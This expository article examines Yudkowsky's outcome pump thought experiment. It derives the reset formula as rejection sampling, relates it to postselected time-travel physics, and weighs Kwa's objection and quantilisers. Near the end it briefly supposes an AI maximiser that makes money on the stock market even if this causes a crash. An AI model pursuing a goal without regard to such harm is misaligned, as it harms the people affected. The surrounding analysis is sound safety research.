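# The outcome pump thought experiment, and whether sampling conditioned on an outcome is optimisation

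## What is the outcome pump, and what was it meant to show?

The outcome pump is an imaginary device that grants wishes by resetting time until the wish comes true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, introduced it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a short essay about how hard it is to say what one wants. In it, someone uses the pump to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building blows up with her inside. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe with the pump unless it contains everything the wisher cares about. Writers on the risks of AI have cited the story ever since. Some readers have come to doubt it, because it is not obvious that a machine that only repeats chance events until one fits the wish would cause an explosion.

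### The story

Yudkowsky begins by quoting the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to draft wishes that would leave a genie no loophole. Among other conditions, version 1.1 of their wish for immortality specifies a body that heals much faster than average and protection from any illness that causes pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. Yudkowsky thinks the project is futile, and he uses the essay to explain why.

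Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. Some are safe with the request "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", some are dangerous whatever the wish, and the rest have little power or intelligence. He then describes a fire that has trapped the user's aged mother in a building. The user is in a wheelchair and can't go in after her, and nobody is close enough to hear a shout, but the user has an outcome pump in one pocket.

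The pump is "not sentient". It contains a tiny time machine that restarts time whenever the outcome the user asked for fails to happen. If the user connects its sensors to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the coin comes up heads. The user never experiences a string of failed flips because, according to the physicists in the story, a future that contains a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. This also means that the pump kills nobody by discarding a future. The pump works within the laws of physics, and if the requested outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before that outcome can happen.

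Instead of a yes-or-no wish, the user can write what Yudkowsky calls a future function, which gives every outcome its own probability of triggering a reset, lower for better outcomes and higher for worse ones. For example, someone with a mysterious machine that dispenses money could make a reset slightly less likely for a payout of $100 than for a payout of $10. This would make the larger sum more likely, and the user wouldn't need to know how much the machine can pay.

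The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user has to specify the wish with its 3D scanners, which cover the immediate surroundings, and its pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders. The software finds the match and selects everything physically continuous with it, which gives her whole body. The user then defines the future function by her distance from the centre of the building, so that a reset becomes less likely the further away she gets. The user cries "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter.

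At first nothing happens, and the user looks around for a fire engine, or at least a strong, fast runner, to rescue the mother. Then the gas main under the building explodes and throws her shattered body rapidly through the air, away from the building's former centre.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side to guard against such outcomes. Every future function automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly one to any future in which the user presses it. But as the user starts to reach for the button, a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them.

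Suppose the user could try again with a better wish, using a future function that all but rules out any outcome, such as an explosion, that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume. The mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which still satisfies the wish because she is outside the building.

### Why Yudkowsky thought no wish was safe

Yudkowsky classes the pump among the genies for which no wish is safe, because people don't notice what their wishes fail to rule out. If someone begs a passer-by to get their mother out of a burning building, the passer-by might help or might pretend not to hear, but neither of them would think of blowing up the building. Plans that people would find abhorrent never occur to them, so they don't have to consider and reject them. "Get my mother out of the building" therefore sounds like a much safer request than it is,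 because the speaker hasn't thought of the horrible ways of fulfilling it.

He supports this with a case from biology. Some early theorists of group selection, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards and W. C. Allee, expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. A cannibal will leave more offspring than an animal that gives up chances to breed, which is obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky thinks the theorists found cannibalism too ugly to think of, and saw only the solutions they would have used themselves.

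The natural response is to add exceptions to the wish as they come up, but the user would have to judge every way the evening could go beforehand. Yudkowsky writes a parody of how the Open-Source Wish Project might have worded the rescue. It defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half the wisher's genes, and asks for her to be outside the nearest burning building, but without an explosion, without crumbling the walls until the building no longer has any boundaries, and without waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. He compares this to programming a computer to do arithmetic by typing in the answer to every sum separately. People don't need a stored rule against blowing up a burning building with their mother in it, because they can foresee that she would die and reject the plan when they consider it.

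The user also cares about more than her survival. They would rather she were unhurt than badly burned, and rather a fireman walked her out than a giant purple monster seized her, though even the monster would be better than her burning to death. A wormhole that dropped her on a desert island would fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky then asks whether the user would trade the family dog's life for hers, or a convicted murderer's life, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer would change if she had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. Some of these questions are easy and some are horrible, but the distance between her body and the centre of the building is irrelevant to all of them.

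Yudkowsky treats human values as complicated but finite. A brain is finite, so some finite message would describe every judgement its owner would ever make. (The length of the shortest such message is the Kolmogorov complexity of those judgements, a standard measure in computer science.) But that message could be very long, and nobody can tell in advance which parts of it a particular wish will need. This is the reasoning behind the essay's best-known line, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The only safe genie is one that already shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement, and the wisher could let such a genie act without making any wishes.

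This claim about values later became known as the complexity of value. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has an entry called *Complexity of value*, which presents the claim as the proposition that niceness takes a lot of work to specify, even if no AI has any built-in urge to be nasty. Retellings also tied the story more closely to AI. *Value Is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter from 2012, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion but replaces his word "genie" with "[AI]". In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the example is not literally about an AI. In the comments under the essay, he explained that he chose an unintelligent device so that he could talk about the task, whatever machine might end up doing it.

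Unlike the wish-granters in most stories, the pump has no mind. The monkey's paw of the horror tale is malevolent, and genies in other stories misunderstand what people tell them. The pump can't be malevolent or misunderstand, so if a wish goes wrong, the fault must lie in the wish or in how the pump turns chance into results. Yudkowsky spends nearly the whole essay on the wish and only a few short paragraphs on the mechanism.

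### Drawing and choosing

A few ideas from probability theory make the mechanism easier to think about, and a die is enough to introduce them.

An outcome is one complete way for things to turn out. A die roll has six outcomes, one for each face. In the burning building, an outcome is a whole course of events, including who arrives, what collapses, and where the mother is at the end. A probability distribution gives each outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6. The baseline distribution for the burning building gives the probabilities its possible outcomes would have with the pump switched off.

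Conditioning a probability distribution means ruling out some of the outcomes and scaling up the rest in proportion, so that their probabilities add up to one again. Suppose a friend rolls a fair die and tells you only that the number is even. That rules out one, three and five. Two, four and six had a probability of 1/6 each, which adds up to 1/2, so each doubles to 1/3.

Conditioning removes the outcomes that fail the test and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. This is easier to see with a loaded die than a fair one. If six comes up half the time and every other face one time in ten, then before the friend peeks, six is five times as likely as two. Given an even number, the probabilities become 5/7 for six and 1/7 each for two and four, so six is still five times as likely as two.

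The friend could produce the same probabilities without reporting anything by rolling the die until it shows an even number. The pump does something very similar with a yes-or-no wish. The main difference is that nobody lives through the pump's failed attempts.

Optimisation, in the everyday sense, means looking for whatever does best by some measure and taking it. Suppose someone asks for a die showing three or more. One way to meet the request is to keep rolling a fair die until it shows such a number, which gives a three, four, five or six with equal probability, for an average of 4.5. Another is to treat the request as a hint that higher is better and optimise, by setting the die down with the six on top instead of rolling it, which gives a six every time.

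### A re-rolling machine with a maximiser's results

As Yudkowsky describes it, the pump seems to work like the person who keeps rolling. It lets time run, checks the result, and resets if the result is bad. It doesn't plan or compare possible rescues. After pressing Enter, the user looks around for a fire engine or a strong runner, which is sensible because either would also increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building.

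The user's result looks more like a deliberate choice than a chance outcome. Of all the ways the mother could leave the building, the pump produces one that throws her into the air at great speed and kills her. Yudkowsky later adds that a nuclear weapon would maximise her distance "even more effectively", and that at higher levels of genie power her body might leave the Solar System. The money machine's owner is likewise supposed to get a payout that "tends to be as high as possible". It makes sense to discuss power, effectiveness and a search for the highest attainable score when describing a ruthless maximiser, but it's much less clear how they apply to a device that reruns chance events.

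The mother's case is harder to settle by inspection than the coin's because the wish is a matter of degree. A coin either lands heads or it doesn't, but each extra metre between the mother and the building's centre lowers the chance of a reset, and Yudkowsky never states the probabilities that determine by how much.

His argument about unconsidered plans doesn't close the gap either. It explains why the wish is incomplete. The user never thought about gas mains, so the future function contains nothing against exploding them. But that omission only hurts the mother if the pump actually produces an explosion. For that to be likely, let alone certain, something about the device has to favour the explosion over the fire engine.

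Readers have interpreted the pump both as an optimiser and as a random sampler. The summary of Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), an animated version of the essay, presents the pump as an illustration of how hard it is to specify our values to "a powerful optimizer". A commenter on the essay objected that the pump "literally just keeps rerunning until the outcome is satisfied", and that this amounts to drawing at random from what was already possible.

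On the sampling reading, the pump only draws an outcome from the baseline distribution conditioned on the wish coming true. If most people who get out of burning buildings take the stairs or are helped by firemen, the user will most likely see one of those outcomes.

On the maximising reading, the pump in effect selects the outcome that scores highest on the future function, however improbable or harmful. It would select an explosion over a rescue by a fireman if the explosion carried the mother further.

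## What does resetting do to the probabilities?

Because of how its reset rule changes the probabilities, the pump samples outcomes rather than choosing them, whatever the wish. A user can make it behave like a maximiser only by writing a very steep future function.

### The reset formula

Let P(x) be the probability of outcome x with the pump switched off, and let r(x) be the probability that the pump resets time if x occurs. The algebra is simpler with the acceptance probability, a(x) = 1 − r(x), which is the probability that the pump lets x stand.

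In a single run, outcome x occurs with probability P(x), and the pump then keeps it with probability a(x), so the chance that the run ends in x without a reset is P(x)a(x). Adding this up over every possible outcome gives Z, the chance that the run ends without a reset. The chance of a reset is then 1 − Z.

The user might also get x on the second run, if the first one resets. The chance of that is (1 − Z)P(x)a(x). For the third run it is (1 − Z)²P(x)a(x), and so on. The total is P(x)a(x) multiplied by the series 1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …, which adds up to 1/Z. So the probability that the user ends up with x is

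P′(x) = P(x)a(x) / Z

If each run has probability Z of producing the desired outcome, the pump needs 1/Z runs on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. This assumes that every run starts from the same point and that its random events are independent of those in earlier runs. It is a separate question how a real pump would get new randomness for each run.

Because Z is the same for every outcome, it cancels when we compare two of them:

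P′(x) / P′(y) = [P(x) / P(y)] × [a(x) / a(y)]

The new odds between two outcomes are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of their acceptance probabilities. An outcome that was very unlikely to begin with therefore becomes the likely one only if its acceptance probability is correspondingly many times higher than the other's.

A yes-or-no wish gives no such advantage. The pump always accepts an outcome that satisfies the wish, so the relative odds of these outcomes stay the same, as with the loaded die. Suppose a wish could come true in an ordinary way with probability 3% and in a bizarre way with probability 0.01%. The pump makes each about 33 times as likely, so the ordinary way is still 300 times as likely as the bizarre one.

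A graded wish does change the relative odds. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The acceptance probabilities are therefore 0.01 and 0.99, and for a fair coin the overall acceptance probability Z is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5. Tails ends up with a probability of 0.495/0.5, or 99%, which matches the odds of 99 to 1 that he states. The pump takes two runs on average.

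Those odds depend on the coin being fair, though. If a trick coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, the same settings only reduce the odds in favour of heads from 999:1 to about 10:1, so the user will still usually see heads despite asking quite firmly for tails.

### Rejection sampling

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling, or the acceptance-rejection method. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with introducing it in 1951. Statisticians use it when they want random numbers from one distribution but only have a convenient way to draw them from another. They draw a number from the convenient distribution and keep it with a probability that depends on how much more common it is in the distribution they want. If they reject it, they draw again.

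The pump's user sets the acceptance probabilities directly, by writing a future function, and gets whatever distribution follows, whereas the statistician chooses the distribution first and calculates the acceptance probabilities from it.

The method also shows that a graded wish is a kind of conditioning. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) states this as a theorem. Each draw x comes with an independent random number U, spread evenly between zero and one, and the statistician keeps x only if U is no greater than the acceptance probability. The kept draws have exactly the distribution of x conditioned on U passing that test.

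We can imagine a spinner inside the pump that lands on a number between zero and one. The graded wish about the coin then becomes a yes-or-no wish about the coin and the spinner together, satisfied by either tails with a spin of at most 0.99 or heads with a spin of at most 0.01. The pump discards every other combination and does not change the relative odds of those that remain. The sampling reading is therefore correct for graded wishes too, provided the condition includes the spinner.

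The formula for the number of runs is also easy to check on a computer. In a worked example in *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026), the predicted acceptance rate was 62.5%, or one draw in every 1.6, and the program accepted 61.1% of its draws.

### How steep must the wish be?

Yudkowsky's other numerical example is a machine that dispenses money. A $10 payout has a reset probability of 99.999999%, and a $100 payout has a reset probability of 99.99999%. Their acceptance probabilities are therefore one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Resetting multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten, but $10 is still the likelier result if the machine would be more than ten times as likely to pay $10 as $100 without resets.

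The long strings of nines make the pressure look much stronger than it is. The odds depend only on the ratio of the acceptance probabilities, so probabilities of 0.1 for $10 and 1 for $100 would give the same odds. If these were the only two payouts, the pump would need at most ten runs on average instead of tens of millions.

The nines do leave room to favour larger payouts. An acceptance probability can't be greater than one, so a user who already accepts every $100 payout can't favour $1,000 over it. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the acceptance probability can keep rising in proportion to the payout up to a billion dollars.

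Yudkowsky expects a result that "tends to be as high as possible", but a factor of ten isn't enough for that. To see what would be enough, suppose each outcome has a score s(x), and let the acceptance probability be proportional to exp(k × s(x)), where k sets how steeply acceptance rises with the score. The odds between two outcomes become

P′(x) / P′(y) = [P(x) / P(y)] × exp(k[s(x) − s(y)])

When k is zero, the score makes no difference and the pump reproduces the baseline. As k grows, the exponential eventually outweighs any fixed ratio of baseline probabilities, however lopsided, and the outcome with the highest score takes nearly all the probability. This is the maximising reading. (If several outcomes tie for the highest score, they share the probability in their baseline proportions, so some sampling is left even at the extreme.)

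Suppose the best outcome has a baseline probability of p and scores Δ higher than the runner-up. It is guaranteed to be more likely than all the other outcomes combined once k is large enough that exp(kΔ) is greater than (1 − p)/p. With a one-point lead, this takes a k of about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome and about 27.6 for a one-in-a-trillion outcome. Because k is in the exponent, these small values produce acceptance ratios of a million to one and a trillion to one.

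The money machine shows the change from one kind of behaviour to the other. Suppose that it normally pays $10 98.9% of the time, $100 1% of the time and $1,000 0.1% of the time. If the score is the natural logarithm of the payout, the acceptance probability is proportional to the payout raised to the power k. Setting k = 1 matches the ratio in Yudkowsky's example. The last column gives the average number of runs if the pump always accepts $1,000.

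| k | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Chance of $1,000 | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 83.2% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 84 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 8.3% | 83.4% | 834 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 989 |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 999 |

At k = 1 the user's average payout rises from about $12 to about $101, but the machine still pays $10 five times out of six. At k = 3 it nearly always pays the maximum.

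As k grows further, the average number of runs approaches 1,000. A yes-or-no wish for $1,000 would take the same number on average, since the machine pays $1,000 once in 1,000 tries. So at its steepest, a graded wish is the same as a yes-or-no wish for the best possible outcome, except that the user doesn't have to know beforehand what that outcome is.

Yudkowsky's claim about the money machine is therefore true only for some future functions. It is false for the one he gives, unless large payouts were already fairly common. The same applies to the wish about the mother's distance from the building.

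### Many failed runs, or none

The derivation above describes a loop of failed runs that ends when the pump accepts an outcome. But the physicists in Yudkowsky's story say there are no failed runs, only a single history in which the pump was never going to reset.

The probabilities come out the same. If each possible history includes whether the pump resets at the end, the histories that end in x without a reset have a total probability of P(x)a(x). Removing every history that contains a reset leaves a total probability of Z, so rescaling the remaining histories to add up to one gives x a probability of P(x)a(x)/Z again.

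The user couldn't tell the two pictures apart, because in both they have no memory or record of a failure. With k = 1 and Yudkowsky's original nines, the money machine in the table would need about 84 million runs on average. Those runs all happen in the looping picture, while only one run happens in the other.

A reader in the comments under the essay recalled science fiction with a similar device, which another reader identified as Isaac Asimov's stories about a substance called thiotimoline. As the first reader remembered it, the substance has to end up soaked in water, so a person can influence events by resolving to pour the water only if they like the outcome. All the other probabilities shift as if the soaking were certain. This version also conditions on an outcome without repeating any time.

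The two pictures need different assumptions. In the looping picture, the accepted outcomes keep their relative odds because each run is an ordinary run. If inconsistent histories simply never happen, we know that they have probability zero, but not how to divide the probability among the remaining histories. Keeping their relative odds is the natural choice, but it is an extra law of nature, and not all physicists who have tried to write down laws for time travel have chosen it.

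### Time travel by postselection

General relativity allows closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past, though nobody has ever observed one. *Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) proposes a theory of how quantum systems would behave on such a curve. This theory is the nearest thing in physics to the pump. It uses postselection, which means keeping only the runs of a random process that end in a chosen result.

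The theory builds on quantum teleportation, a real procedure for transferring the state of one particle to another. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, share a pair of entangled particles, so measurements on the two are correlated in a way that no ordinary shared information could explain. Alice measures her half together with a third particle, whose state she wants to send. In the simplest case, there are four equally likely results. She tells Bob which one she got, and he makes a matching correction that puts his half in the third particle's original state.

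For one of the four results, Bob has nothing to correct, because his particle was already in the right state before Alice made her measurement. He can't exploit this, because he can't know in advance that she will get that result. But if the result were guaranteed, Alice could send a state into the past. Lloyd and colleagues propose that a closed timelike curve behaves as if that result were guaranteed.

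The mathematics closely resembles the reset formula. Quantum theory assigns each possible history an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives a probability. Lloyd and colleagues take the amplitude of the histories that are consistent with the loop and rescale it to one. If that amplitude is zero to begin with, the event can't happen. In a longer paper, Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation*, wrote the general rule as

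ρ → CρC† / Tr[CρC†]

Here ρ is the state of an ordinary system that interacts with the curve, C describes the effect of the interaction, and C† is the conjugate transpose of C. The numerator corresponds to P(x)a(x), and the denominator is a single number that corresponds to Z. *Tracing the Loop* (2026) points out that dividing by this number makes an otherwise linear rule non-linear. In ordinary quantum mechanics, undisturbed systems evolve without such a step.

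Brun and Wilde (2010), in *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed timelike curves*, showed how to use the theory to force the result of a measurement, which is in effect a design for the pump's yes-or-no wish. The circuit uses a single qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, that travels back in time, and a second system that records the result of the measurement. If the record shows anything but the result the user wants, the circuit flips the qubit, whose state is then inconsistent with its own past. Every unwanted result therefore creates a paradox and cannot occur, and the circuit rescales the probabilities of the remaining results. The user can also rule out one result and accept all the others.

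Noise makes the selection a matter of degree. *Computational complexity of injective projected entangled pair states* (2025) shows that one kind of error on the time-travelling qubit makes a curve that should select the result 0 select 1 instead. The noisy curve therefore weights 0 by 1 − q and 1 by q, where q depends on the amount of noise. If q is 1%, these weights equal the acceptance probabilities of Yudkowsky's coin.

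Small imperfections in the rest of the apparatus matter even more. In the grandfather paradox, a time traveller goes back and kills her grandfather, so she is never born and can't make the trip. In the quantum version, a qubit goes back and flips itself from "alive" to "dead". A perfect flip leaves no consistent history, but any real flip has some small amplitude for leaving the qubit as it was. Lloyd and colleagues rescale that amplitude to one, so the flip always fails. This corresponds to the traveller's gun misfiring, however reliable it normally is.

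This is the reset formula with a tiny Z. When the wish excludes nearly every outcome, whatever remains gets all the probability, even if it was a fault so unlikely that an engineer would normally ignore it. The outcome still had to be possible beforehand. Lloyd and colleagues stress that anything that happens on one of their curves can also happen in ordinary quantum mechanics with some probability.

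### The photon experiment

Lloyd and colleagues also tested the grandfather paradox with single photons from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor light source. Each photon carried two qubits. Its polarisation stood for the traveller going forward in time, and its path through the apparatus stood for the traveller going back. An optical element entangled the two qubits at the start.

The "gun" was a wave plate, which rotates polarisation. At one extreme setting it left the polarisation unchanged, so the photon survived, and at the other it flipped the polarisation, so the photon killed its past self. Two further qubits, also stored in the photon's path, recorded the polarisation before and after the shot. If the records agreed, the gun had misfired.

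At the end, the experimenters measured polarisation and path together and kept only the photons that came out in the initial entangled state, counting these as the cases in which time travel had succeeded. To check the apparatus, they fed in each of the four standard entangled states. The correct one passed with probability 0.96 ± 0.08, and the other three with probabilities 0.10 ± 0.11, 0.02 ± 0.05 and 0.02 ± 0.05.

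Among the photons that the experimenters kept, the probability of finding the records in disagreement was 0.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with the gun never having hit a kept photon's past self. As the experimenters made the gun more reliable, fewer photons passed the final test. The interference pattern used to measure the equipment's quality had a visibility of 93 ± 3%, where a perfect set-up would reach 100%.

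The experimenters simulated time travel by discarding the runs in which it would have failed, and they said that nobody has seen any sign of a real closed timelike curve. The result confirms that postselected photons behave as quantum mechanics predicts, but it can't show whether a real curve would postselect.

More recent simulations have the same limit. In *Experimental simulation of postselected closed timelike curves for decoding scrambled quantum information*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used quantum processors from Quantinuum and IBM to run a circuit that, in the runs they kept, could be read as recovering information before anyone had produced it. They too state that no physical time travel took place. Recovering one qubit perfectly in their scheme can mean keeping only a quarter of the runs on average, whereas a real pump would let the user avoid the discarded runs.

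### A rival theory and an objection

The physicist David Deutsch published the older and better-known theory in 1991. He requires the state that comes out of the curve in the past to be the same as the state that goes in, without discarding anything. At least one state always meets this condition. If several do, he picks the one with the most entropy, roughly the most random.

The two theories give different solutions to the grandfather paradox. Deutsch's solution is an even mixture of alive and dead. A traveller who enters the loop alive comes out dead and one who enters dead comes out alive, which leaves the mixture unchanged and therefore consistent. Lloyd and colleagues note that the killing always succeeds in this version, whereas in their own theory it always fails.

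Brun and Wilde's method of building the pump wouldn't work under Deutsch's theory. Their circuit removes unwanted results by making them paradoxical, but under Deutsch's rule every result has some consistent state, so the coin would keep its ordinary odds. So time travel alone doesn't imply the reset formula, which depends on postselection.

Lloyd and colleagues prefer their own theory, partly because it needs no separate rule about entropy. But they concede that nobody can settle the question without a full quantum theory of gravity or an actual curve to test. *An equivalence between time-symmetry and cyclic causality in quantum theory* (2025) still presents the two as distinct alternatives.

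Ralph (2011), in *Problems with modelling closed timelike curves as post-selected teleportation*, objected that postselection lets a time machine affect events from before it was built. In his example, Alice and Bob share an entangled pair of particles, and Alice measures hers before Bob builds a time machine. Bob then chooses what to do to his particle before sending it through, and his choice determines the result Alice got. He could therefore read the proof of a theorem in a book and send it back to Alice, who publishes it in that same book, without anyone ever having worked it out.

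In *A reply to "Problems with modelling closed timelike curves as post-selected teleportation"*, Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2011) answered that Ralph had left out the step in which Bob reads the book. They tried two ways of including it. In one, the whole process had an amplitude of zero, so it couldn't happen. In the other, Bob could send only one fixed message, so he couldn't send an arbitrary theorem.

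Bub and Stairs (2014), in *Quantum Interactions with Closed Timelike Curves and Superluminal Signaling*, argue that two examples are not a general proof that the paradox is impossible, but that Ralph's circuit doesn't clearly work either. Alice has to measure her particle to read the message, and Bob may then make a choice that conflicts with her result. Ralph assumes that postselection would have forced her to get a different result, but Bub and Stairs think it just as plausible that Bob's particle would fail to interact with the curve. They also argue that messages to the past are possible in both theories, using a different arrangement that relays the signal through a third person.

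The same question arises for the pump if the user flips the coin before switching the device on. Brun and Wilde describe two possibilities for a measurement made before the curve exists. The measurement may keep its ordinary odds, and a small later fault prevents the contradiction, or it may already have come out the way the curve requires. They consider the second more natural if the equipment is perfect.

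## Would the pump rescue the mother or blow up the building?

If the pump only draws from what could have happened anyway, it will usually rescue the mother. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the comments under the essay. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw people out, so Kwa argued that the explosion would happen only if the future function strongly favoured it over a rescue. Even a reset probability of 99% wouldn't be enough, he wrote, unless the building was already likely to explode. He concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong to call every wish unsafe, and that "only wishes with very low prior probability are unsafe", meaning wishes that would have been very unlikely to come true with the pump switched off.

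Kwa illustrated this with two wishes, both of which always accept an outcome in which the mother is more than 100 metres from the building. The first gives her 5 seconds to get there and resets failures with a probability of 0.999999. Kwa thought it might cause something strange, such as an explosion. The second gives her 20 minutes and resets failures with a probability of 0.999. Kwa expected it to save her unless the fire left her almost no chance of getting that far, in which case she might jump and someone would carry her body away.

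Yudkowsky never says when the pump measures the mother's distance, although the gas main in his story explodes only moments after the user presses Enter. If it does so after 5 seconds, she would have to average 72 km/h to be 100 metres away, much faster than any sprinter, let alone one carrying someone. Twenty minutes would leave time for a fire engine to arrive.

### A limit on amplified harm

The reset formula puts a ceiling on how much more likely the pump can make any particular harm. Let H be a set of outcomes that the user would consider harmful, such as all those in which the gas main explodes. Its probability with the pump on, P′(H), is the sum of P(x)a(x) over every outcome x in H, divided by Z. No acceptance probability is greater than one, so that sum can't be greater than P(H). Therefore

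P′(H) ≤ P(H) / Z

Z is the average acceptance probability, weighted by the baseline, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it. If the highest reset probability anywhere in the future function is r_max, then Z is at least 1 − r_max, which gives

P′(H) ≤ P(H) / (1 − r_max)

If the pump's reset probability never exceeds 99%, it can make a harm at most 100 times as likely. An explosion with a baseline probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. This holds for every future function with that limit, even one written to cause the explosion by resetting every other outcome 99% of the time.

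Kwa's remark about buildings that were already likely to explode follows from the odds. If acceptance probabilities range from 0.01 to 1, the pump can multiply the odds of an explosion by at most 100. An explosion can then become more likely than not only if its baseline probability is about 1% or more, which is very high for a house fire that lasts a few more minutes.

The version with r_max is easy to use but sometimes useless. With a strict yes-or-no wish, the pump resets every failure, so r_max is one and the formula divides by zero. This version is also useless for Yudkowsky's pump, whatever the wish, because the Emergency Regret Button adds futures with a reset probability of nearly one. The version with Z works in both cases. For a strict wish, Z is the prior probability of the wish, so a wish that would have come true 30% of the time without the pump can make a harm at most 3.3 times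 as likely. Futures in which the user presses the button lower Z only slightly unless the user would have pressed it often.

### Twenty minutes at the fire

The figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose that with the pump off, the mother has a 25% chance of leaving the building alive within 20 minutes in a firefighter's arms, a 5% chance of leaving it dead, and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. Otherwise she is still inside after 20 minutes. To match Kwa's wish, suppose also that anyone who leaves the building ends up more than 100 metres away.

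| Result after 20 minutes | Pump off | Every failure reset | Failures reset 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters bring her out alive | 25% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Firefighters bring out her body | 5% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| An explosion throws her clear | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| She is still inside | about 70% | 0% | 0.2% |

The strict wish takes 3.3 runs on average. It makes the explosion 3.3 times as likely, as the bound allows, but this is still only about 3 in a million. Kwa's reset probability of 0.999 gives almost the same result, because a wish this easy usually succeeds within a few runs, so the pump rarely accepts a failure.

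The probability of the explosion is the hardest to guess, but the answer doesn't depend on it much. If it were a thousand times higher, at one in 1,000, the strict wish would still produce an explosion only 0.3% of the time. A yes-or-no wish preserves the relative odds of the outcomes that satisfy it, so it can make an explosion more likely than a live rescue only if the explosion was already more likely without the wish.

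### A wish that rewards distance

The user's wish in Yudkowsky's story rewards every extra metre, however far away the mother already is, rather than asking for 100 metres. Yudkowsky could reply to Kwa that this causes the explosion. Another commenter, who otherwise sided with Kwa, agreed that the result depends on the details of the function, but thought some fairly simple version would make the pump more or less safe.

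With the invented figures, those details would have to be extreme. The live rescue starts out 250,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the pump accepts it more than 250,000 times as readily. Since an acceptance probability can't exceed one, the pump would have to accept fewer than four in every million live rescues. The user would therefore have to set a reset probability above 99.9996% for a future in which a fireman carries their mother out unharmed.

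Suppose the mother is 5 metres from the building's centre if she stays inside, 50 metres away if firefighters bring her out, and 100 metres away if an explosion throws her. If the acceptance probability is proportional to distance, the pump brings her out alive 68% of the time and dead 14% of the time, and leaves her inside 19% of the time. With the pump running, the explosion has a probability of about 5 in a million. For the explosion to become more likely than the live rescue, doubling the distance would have to make acceptance 250,000 times as likely, so acceptance would have to rise with roughly the eighteenth power of distance. Nobody would write that function by accident, although someone who only wanted the greatest possible distance might write it on purpose.

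The explosion in the story depends on an early measurement as well as a steep function. Within 20 minutes, an ambulance could take the mother several kilometres away, further than a gas explosion would throw her. If the pump measures her distance at that point, a function that rewards distance will favour the ambulance over the explosion, however steep the function is. Making it steeper would favour longer drives, and eventually stranger events that carried her further still.

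### Five seconds at the fire

An early deadline can produce the explosion even without a steep preference for distance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a freak rescue has a one-in-10-billion chance of getting the mother 100 metres away within 5 seconds, and an explosion has a one-in-100-million chance of throwing her that far.

| Result after 5 seconds | Pump off | Every failure reset | Failures reset 99.9999% of the time |
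|---|---|---|---|
| A rescue gets her 100 metres away | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1% |
| She is still within 100 metres | nearly 100% | 0% | 99% |

If the pump resets every failure, it will almost certainly blow up the building, after about 99 million runs on average. The explosion was already 100 times as likely as the rescue, and resetting failures doesn't change that ratio. The user caused the problem by setting a deadline that no fireman could meet.

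Kwa's reset probability of 0.999999 gives a much milder result. The pump doesn't reset after one failure in every million, and an explosion occurs only once in 100 million runs, so the pump will nearly always stop at a failure first. The mother is then still in the building 5 seconds after the user pressed Enter, and a fire engine may yet arrive. The pump raises the explosion's probability almost a millionfold, nearly the most the bound allows, but only to 1%. On these figures, Kwa's own example of a dangerous wish would usually do nothing. It would usually cause the explosion only if the explosion's baseline probability were above about one in a million.

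A wish for a very unlikely outcome can therefore avoid being very dangerous if the user lets the pump stop without achieving it. Under a strict wish, the pump has to keep running until it succeeds, although Yudkowsky's time machine might break down first.

### Quantilisers

Kwa thought Yudkowsky made this mistake because he wrote the essay before anyone knew about quantilisers. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers as a decision rule for AI systems in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.

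A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average score on the goal it has been given. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks from the top 10%. If hardly any human would crash the market to make money, the quantiliser is unlikely to do so either.

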